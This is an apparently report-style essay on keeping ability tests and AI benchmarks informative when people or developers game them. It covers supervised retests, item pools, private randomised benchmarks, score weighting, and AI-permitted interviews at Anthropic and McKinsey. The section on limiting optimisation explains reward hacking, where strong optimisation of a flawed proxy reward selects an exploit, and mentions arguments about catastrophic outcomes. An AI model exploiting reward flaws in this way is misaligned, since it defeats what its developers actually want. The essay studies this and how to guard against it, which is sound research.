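Recruiters seldom learn whether an application they rejected was genuine, so most of them can only guess. Like the ISE survey, this one counted employers, not applicants, so the 89% could reflect very few mistakes. Greenhouse also has an interest in showing that current screening fails, because its chief executive recommends offering every applicant an interview with a voice AI and the company has its own voice AI team. The recruiters may well be right, given how often detectors make mistakes. An employer could find out by giving a supervised test to random samples of the people it flagged and the people it did not.

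## Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

Employers and AI developers can protect a cognitive metric by making the test harder to game or by making less depend on the score. Most of these remedies cost money or provide less information about the people or models being tested.

### Supervision

Supervising tests stops the simplest kinds of cheating. Campion, Campion and Strah (2025), in *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types*, cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that people scored 0.20 SD higher on ability tests without supervision, and 0.27 SD higher when the results mattered. Those studies predate chatbots, so the gap may now be larger.

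Supervisors can watch test-takers over video instead of in person. Campion and colleagues compared 902 applicants to an American government organisation who took its assessments at home, supervised over video, with 891 who took them on site. The organisation switched between the two formats during the pandemic, so applicants could not choose. After adjusting for the job applied for, the researchers found no difference in scores on the ability test. The test covered job knowledge, verbal skills and judgement in work situations, rather than abstract reasoning.

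With samples of this size, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.1 SD. If 3% of the remote applicants had cheated and gained 1 SD each, the average would have risen by only 0.03 SD. The data end in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether someone watching by video would notice an applicant using AI on a hidden device.

Remote supervision saves travel but takes a lot of staff time. Each applicant had a personal supervisor for a one-hour test and a 45-minute written exercise. The supervisor checked the applicant's driving licence, looked around the room and watched the applicant's screen. Applicants rated the remote and onsite assessments about equally fair.

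An employer can save time by giving a supervised retest only to the most promising applicants. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants cheat on an unsupervised test by copying a model that scores at the 95th percentile. If the employer invites the top 130 to the retest, that group will include all 30 cheats and the 100 best honest scorers. If it invites only the top 100, about 30 of those honest applicants will miss the retest and remain excluded even if it catches the cheats.

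Campion and colleagues also cite a 2012 simulation in which unsupervised testing led to better hires despite more cheating, because it attracted so many more applicants that the employer could raise the cut-off. Unsupervised testing is less attractive when a chatbot can produce top scores, because a higher cut-off then favours applicants who used one.

### Fresh questions

Even when a test is supervised, applicants can memorise questions beforehand that earlier applicants have passed on. Test developers can limit the benefit by giving each applicant a different selection from a large pool. Suppose an applicant can normally solve half the questions on a 30-question test. If all 30 have leaked and she has memorised the answers, she gains 15 marks. If her 30 questions come from a pool of 300, of which 60 have leaked, she will meet about six leaked questions and gain about three marks.

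The employer then needs ten times as many questions, and good ones are expensive. Sommer and Arendasy describe the usual process, in which experts write each question, an independent panel checks it for accuracy and fairness, and the writers revise it until the panel is satisfied. The developers then test it on people to see how hard it is. They also have to keep replacing questions that leak.

Automatic item generation uses software to produce questions from templates, rules or a language model. Psychologists distinguish a question's radicals, the features that affect its difficulty, from its incidentals, which do not. In a matrix puzzle, the number of rules might be a radical and the choice of shapes an incidental. A program that changes only the incidentals can produce many versions of a question, all about equally difficult.

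Such clones protect a test against memorised answers, but they hardly reduce the retest effect, because a method that worked on the original also works on the clone. Sommer and Arendasy say that test developers also need questions that combine different radicals but are equally difficult. These are harder to produce, since the developer must predict how each combination affects difficulty.

Offering free practice adds to the cost because developers need another pool of questions, which should resemble those in the real test without duplicating them. Sommer and Arendasy add that developers should be able to make the real test harder, to counteract the higher scores that practice produces.

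AI evaluators face the same choice between fixed and fresh questions. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue for generating new scenarios instead of using a fixed list that models can memorise, but they report no experiment. Olmo 3's results on murder mysteries suggest that superficial changes, such as changing only the suspects, would leave most of the inflation from practice in place.

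### Private and randomised tests

Even if every question is new, a developer who knows which abilities a benchmark covers can neglect the others. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game. An evaluator announces how it will score models, a developer trains the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator publishes the result. Each task that the evaluator scores can be a whole benchmark.

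They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the most useful model if it leaves anything out. In the proof, one omitted task matters a great deal to society, and a different model does best on it. The developer gains nothing by choosing that model, because the score depends only on the published tasks. The proof shows only that a published test can fail. If training on the published tasks also improves the omitted ones, as training on mathematics sometimes does, the harm may be small.

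Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide among ten equally important abilities, and *x* units spent on one ability produce a value of √*x*. If the evaluator announces that it will test four particular abilities, the developer puts 2.5 units into each of them and achieves a total value of 4 × √2.5, or about 6.3. If the evaluator still tests only four abilities but keeps its choice secret, and the developer considers all ten equally likely to be tested, the developer puts one unit into each and achieves a total value of 10.

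In the simplest mechanism that Truong and colleagues propose, the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection and uses the result as the score. The developer then does best by training for each task according to how likely it thinks that task is. They prove that the resulting loss to society is at most

4*B* × (distance between the developer's beliefs and society's needs),

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If two tasks matter equally but the developer expects them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*.

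Keeping the collection secret matters more here than drawing tasks from it at random. If the developer knew the whole collection, its expected score would be its average over those tasks, so it would train only for them. The benefit also disappears if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator has only mathematics tasks.

The random draw becomes important when the evaluator repeats the test, because each round reveals some of the collection. Truong and colleagues prove that after *t* rounds with *k* tasks each, the loss is at most

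4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of possible tasks. The table assumes 1,000 possible tasks, ten rounds, and a model whose scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Tasks per round | *kt*/(*kt* + *N*) | Upper limit on the loss | Standard error of one round's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200/1,200 = 0.17 | 0.67*B* | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 | 2*B* | 3.0 points |

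Using 100 tasks a round instead of 20 cuts the variance of the score to about a fifth, but it reveals the collection five times as fast. The limits are upper bounds, so the actual loss may be smaller. The loss cannot exceed *B*, so a limit of 2*B* provides no information. The formula is informative only while the number of tasks the developer has seen is less than a third of the number in the collection, which here allows 16 rounds of 20 tasks or three rounds of 100.

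The formula also assumes that the developer knows about every task and starts with beliefs that match society's needs. It gives those beliefs as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks. A developer that learned faster from the published results would specialise sooner.

An evaluator can counteract the leaks by adding neglected abilities to its selection, which it might discover from user complaints or an audit of its tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark. The loss kept growing when the evaluator never changed its selection, but rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected it. Real companies may not behave like the simulated developer, which always trained for the score it expected.

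Their formula for the best number of tasks per round is

*k* = σρ*N*/(√(ρ*N*) − σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks and ρ is the share of the selection that the evaluator corrects each round. With 1,000 tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and a σ of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it recommends about three tasks. The standard error would be 17 points, far too large to compare close rivals. The formula gives this answer because it treats one unit of score variance as exactly as costly as one unit of its measure of misalignment. A customer choosing between two models would probably want many more tasks.

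Correction is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

### Giving each score less to decide

People have less reason to inflate a score that counts for less. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, halving the weight on a test score reduces the bias by three quarters. The employer loses little by doing this if it has other good evidence.

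The table below compares ways to hire 5% of applicants. It assumes validities of 0.31 for the test and 0.42 for a structured interview, no correlation between the two among applicants, and no gaming.

| How the employer chooses | Share of applicants interviewed | Expected job performance (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test scores | None | 0.64 |
| Lottery among the top 20% on the test | None | 0.43 |
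| Top 20% on the test, then the best quarter of them by interview | 20% | 0.97 |
| Interview only | 100% | 0.87 |
| Test and interview, with the best weights | 100% | 1.08 |
| Test and interview, with half as much weight on the test | 100% | 1.03 |

Halving the weight on the test loses only 0.05 SD. Using the test as a pass mark and then interviewing those who pass is nearly as good, and it requires only a fifth as many interviews. Extra marks don't help applicants who have already passed, but the incentive to gain marks is now concentrated around the pass mark, where a single mark can decide whether someone gets an interview.

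When nobody games the test, hiring by lottery among those who pass loses a third of the benefit of testing. But the lottery also reduces the advantage of practice. If a few applicants practise and raise their scores by 0.4 standard deviations, their chance of a job rises from 5% to 11% when the employer takes the highest scorers, but only to 8% with the lottery.

Lotteries are more attractive when some top scores are fraudulent. In the earlier example with 20 cheats among 1,000 applicants, hiring the top 20 is no better than hiring at random. A lottery among the top 200, of whom only a tenth are cheats, would select people whose average ability is 1.16 SD higher. Good applicants may still object to losing a job by chance, and an employer that can afford interviews will usually do better by using them.

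Combining several measures dilutes a distortion in any one of them. The organisation that Campion and colleagues studied averaged applicants' scores on an ability test, a written case exercise and a structured interview, each on a seven-point scale, and passed everyone whose average was above 5.25. Remote applicants scored 0.16 points higher than onsite applicants in the interview but only 0.04 points higher overall, partly because their test scores were slightly lower before adjusting for the job. Still, 67% of remote applicants passed, compared with 62% of onsite applicants.

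Combining several measures offers much less protection if one method of cheating works on all of them. Suppose an employer averages three measures that correlate at 0.3 with one another. If a chatbot adds 0.5 SD to one of them, the applicant's average rises by 0.23 SD. If it adds 0.5 SD to all three, the average rises by 0.68 SD, which is larger than the gain on any single measure because averages vary less between applicants than single scores do. The employer should therefore include at least one measure that is hard to game in the same way, such as a supervised interview alongside two online tests.

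Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends against combining measures into a single score, since improvements on one can hide a decline on another. For an automated hiring system, the article suggests separate measures of accuracy, of equal selection rates between groups, and of consistent results across different sets of applicants. Someone then has to decide what to do when the measures conflict. A company choosing one AI system can do this, but a recruiter with 1,000 applicants hardly can, and needs some rule for combining scores at the first stage.

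### Limiting optimisation in AI training

AI developers can also limit how far training pushes a model towards an imperfect reward. As Gao and colleagues' curves showed, the best model can come well before the one with the highest reward. Developers therefore often stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about such limits that they call Goldilocks' Law. A policy, in their model, is a way of behaving. The AI system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows neither its surroundings nor what its designer wants. Training then chooses the probabilities that maximise

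λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL,

where λ is the strength of optimisation and KL is the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. The solution gives each of the original policies a probability proportional to e^(λ × its proxy reward).

Suppose there are 100 such policies. Fifty are useless, with a proxy reward and true value of 0. Another 49 are good, with both equal to 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the reward, so its proxy reward is 2 but its true value is −1.

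| λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −0.78 |

Mild optimisation mostly favours the good policies over the useless ones. Strong optimisation finds the exploit.

The theorem concerns a designer who can convey only limited information about what they want. However small that amount, there is a proxy reward within the limit, and a positive λ, for which the system does better than its starting point. Marklund and colleagues assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, that the proxy is fixed in advance, and that the system has an accurate model of its environment. They also assume that at least two of the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value, since otherwise choosing between them could not improve the result.

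This does not mean that every proxy is useful in moderation, since a reward for wrong answers could do harm at any strength. Developers also can't use the theorem to work out which λ to use. Marklund and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractical amount of information, but that result requires stronger assumptions. The basic version assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that different groups are unrelated.

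A developer deciding when to stop training needs a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. Keeping a benchmark's scores out of the reward helps preserve it for this use. If the developer then uses the benchmark to choose among versions saved during training, the chosen version's score will still be partly due to luck. The developer can avoid reporting an inflated score by testing that version on a second set of questions that had no influence on training or selection.

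Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities, as stopping early does, also limits how useful it can be. They suggest updating the reward as people observe the system's behaviour, which might allow more optimisation but requires continual human feedback.

### Tests that allow AI

Some employers let applicants use AI and grade the joint result. Applicants who would have used it secretly lose their advantage, and the test more closely resembles modern work. But if the model can do the whole test alone, an applicant can get the model's score without contributing anything.

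Anthropic has met this problem repeatedly. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a test he designed for engineers who make AI models run faster. More than 1,000 applicants took it. They had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip and could use AI. He says the test helped identify excellent engineers with little experience on paper, though he gives examples rather than an estimate of the test's validity.

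By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher on the test if they had let Claude 3.7 Sonnet do it for them. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant. Hume wrote a new, two-hour version that started where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. It worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

He rejected a ban on AI, partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Colleagues also suggested requiring applicants to beat what Claude could do alone. But people typically spent half their time understanding the problem, while Claude was already improving the program. He feared applicants would do best by sitting back and watching Claude.

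Hume based his next attempt on a difficult problem from his own work, and Claude solved that too. He finally chose puzzles that use a tiny, unusual set of programming instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did badly on them. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work. However, the new test is less like the job, which Hume regrets. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the puzzles may not have stayed difficult for long.

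Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* calls this the treadmill problem. Its author also wrote a new take-home challenge, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved it almost on the first attempt. A small employer that hires two engineers a year would struggle to redesign its test after every model release.

An interview can reveal more than the finished work can. According to Fortune (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey began asking some applicants to use its internal AI tool, Lilli, in final-round interviews. The pilot did not affect hiring decisions at first. Management Consulted's *McKinsey Lilli Interview* (2026) reports that by July the AI interview counted as much as any other at the offices that used it, and that applicants now used the free version of ChatGPT.

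Applicants start a business case without AI, use it for part of the analysis, and finish without it. The interviewer looks at whether they notice weak answers and check the numbers. McKinsey's director of talent assessment told Management Consulted that the firm can teach people to write prompts and is more interested in how well they question the AI's output. Giving everyone the same free tool also prevents applicants from buying an advantage with a better model.

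Bain, a rival firm, reportedly gives applicants 40 minutes alone with ChatGPT and a client's files, followed by a 10-minute presentation and 30 minutes of questions. The questions make it harder for applicants to present work they do not understand, but take as much interviewer time as many ordinary interviews. Neither firm seems to have published evidence that its format predicts job performance.

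### AI fluency as the next target

Skill at working with AI is itself becoming a target. TechRadar's *Why your best-interviewing AI candidate may not be your best AI hire*, an opinion article, cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that demand for AI fluency rose nearly sevenfold in two years. The coaching company Management Consulted already sells practice for the McKinsey interview, including a guide to prompts and an AI coach, and advises applicants to question every output and explain their choices aloud.

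Some of this coaching probably teaches useful habits, such as recalculating important figures, which reduces mistakes at work. But applicants can also learn to sound sceptical without getting better at recognising errors, and an interviewer who rewards visible doubt will reward them anyway.

A better test would include both correct and incorrect AI answers, and score how applicants treat each. Suppose three of ten answers are wrong. An applicant who rejects everything catches all three errors but rejects seven good answers. One who rejects two of the wrong answers and accepts six of the right ones has shown better judgement, even though she expressed less doubt. Coaches could still raise this score, but they would find it harder to do so without teaching applicants to evaluate answers. The employer would have to change the errors regularly, because applicants would soon share them.

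### Secrecy, fairness and legal duties

Private tests are harder to check. If only the owner can see a test, a biased question may go unnoticed, and a model's developer cannot easily challenge a score. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. Some people may also learn more about a private test than others, such as applicants with friends at the company or developers with close ties to the evaluator.

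An evaluator can keep current questions secret and still publish the scoring rules, representative examples and retired questions. Independent reviewers could examine the current questions in confidence. Examples make preparation fairer, but they also give people more to practise on, and an evaluator who publishes retired questions must pay for new ones. For the developer in the game above, even a list of the abilities tested would bring back the incentive to neglect abilities not on it. An evaluator might therefore publish a list of many more abilities than any one round can test.

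Issues in Science and Technology recommends periodic independent reviews, evaluators with different incentives, and an expiry date for every major benchmark unless someone shows that it still works. Expiry dates would make sense for hiring tests too, but proving that a test still works takes more data than most employers have. Test publishers could pool data from many employers, although they have a financial interest in the result.

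The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Act requires monitoring and reports of serious incidents once a high-risk system is in use. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for hiring systems to 2 December 2027.

These rules apply to the companies that supply and use such systems, not to applicants who use a chatbot. A conventional test that only adds up correct answers probably does not count as AI under the Act, but a language model that grades written answers would. Monitoring could show that such a model favours answers written by AI, but according to the article, the Act does not specify what to do when the monitoring itself becomes predictable.

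### If employers drop the tests

An employer could respond to all these problems by giving up ability tests, but whether this is wise depends on what replaces them. In the table above, interviewing everyone without a test gives an expected performance of 0.87 SD, compared with 1.08 SD for the best combination. An employer that can interview only 20% of applicants loses much more by dropping the test. If it chooses interviewees at random, the best quarter of them should perform 0.53 SD better than the average applicant, compared with 0.97 SD if it uses the test to choose them.

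Few employers would choose at random. Most would probably rely more on degrees, previous employers and written applications, and applicants have reasons to improve those too. Language models have already made cover letters less informative. A degree is harder to fake, but requiring one excludes people who could do the work without it, including those whose best chance to prove their ability is a test.

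Interviews are also open to coaching and AI help. Campion and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT considerably raised applicants' scores in recorded video interviews with no interviewer present. The Next Web's *McKinsey built a free AI tool* reports that coaches for consulting interviews charge $200 to $500 an hour. McKinsey now offers a free tool for unlimited practice on the quantitative part. The tool helps applicants who can't afford a coach but, like free practice for ability tests, it may also raise everyone's interview performance without making them better consultants.

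Flaws in the alternatives don't justify keeping a test that AI or leaked answers have made nearly worthless. An employer could recover much of the lost value by giving a short supervised test to the people it might hire, which would cost less than interviewing everyone.
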